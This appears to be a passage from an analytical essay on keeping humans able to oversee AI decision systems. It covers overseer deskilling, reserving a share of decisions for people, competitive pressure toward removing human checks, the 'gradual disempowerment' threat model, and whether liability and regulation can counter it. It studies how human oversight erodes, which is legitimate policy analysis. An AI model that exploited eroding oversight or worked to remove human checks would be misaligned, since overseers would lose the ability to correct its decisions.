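When the AI handles the ordinary cases, clerks get less practice at judging them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In an automated system, people monitor a machine that usually works and take over when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is when they most need the skills they no longer practise.

Reid and colleagues warn that overseers of AI agents may eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge the agents' work, but they offer no measurements. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.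 The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors also kept performing the examination, while a refund clerk may stop deciding ordinary claims altogether.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations reserve a share of decisions for people. If the marketplace's clerks decided 200 randomly chosen refunds a day without seeing the AI's answer, the work would cost €800 a day and raise the staff cost of the policy with explanations and audits by almost a quarter. The clerks would stay in practice, and managers could compare the AI's decisions with independent ones. Companies are likely to cut this expense first, because its benefit appears only when the AI fails.

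### Pressure from competitors

A company that pays for all these safeguards may compete with one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that an organisation that keeps slower and more expensive people in its decisions loses ground to rivals, so each replacement of people by AI can be sensible on its own. But the paper also argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, so people lose influence as AI replaces that work, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

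This pressure grows with the cost of the safeguard. A marketplace that reviews everything spends €80,000 a day more than a rival with only a money limit, and the rival can use the difference to lower its fees. The policy with explanations and audits costs only €1,800 a day more than the money limit, or nine cents for each refund claim, which a company could bear for years. In software, a company would find it much harder to ignore a rival that really produced 25% more code changes with the same staff.

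Limits on AI seem to be loosening. In the survey of large American firms cited by Biometric Update, far fewer chief information officers refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in November 2025 than in August. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the agents had improved and managers trusted them more.

The main reply is that liability, insurance and regulation can make carelessness expensive enough to remove its advantage. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Uber's €825 million fine to the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. If the marketplace had a turnover of €1 billion and risked a fine of the same proportion, 1.85%, it could lose €18.5 million. Token review saves it €286,000 a year, so honest review is cheaper if the chance of a fine is more than about 1.5% a year. But Uber's fine came six years after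 the first complaint and is under appeal, and a manager with a yearly bonus may not look that far ahead.

An insurer that pays for an AI's mistakes has reason to ask for spending caps and measured catch rates before it sets a premium, but only where somebody can successfully claim for the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for example, treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. A seller who has lost only income gets no compensation under the directive, so it gives an insurer no reason to care about that loss.

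Liability can also push organisations to protect themselves in ways that harm other people. According to Chohlas-Wood, the new charges for SNAP errors have led states to improve their checks, but some have also considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. Either step would reduce the charges a state might face by denying people food assistance. A marketplace that faced large claims for wrongful suspensions might similarly stop accepting sellers of second-hand handbags, whose cases are the hardest to judge.

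Regulation binds competitors too. If every marketplace must have a person decide suspensions, none gains by leaving the person out. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments also compete with one another and may relax their rules to attract business. The UK has already replaced its ban on most significant automated decisions with a rule that permits them with safeguards, although that reform alone doesn't show that competition was the reason. The case for regulation is strongest for harms like a suspension, where the seller knows what happened and can complain to a regulator. It is weaker for a slow loss of human influence, because no single decision may hurt anyone enough to provoke a complaint.
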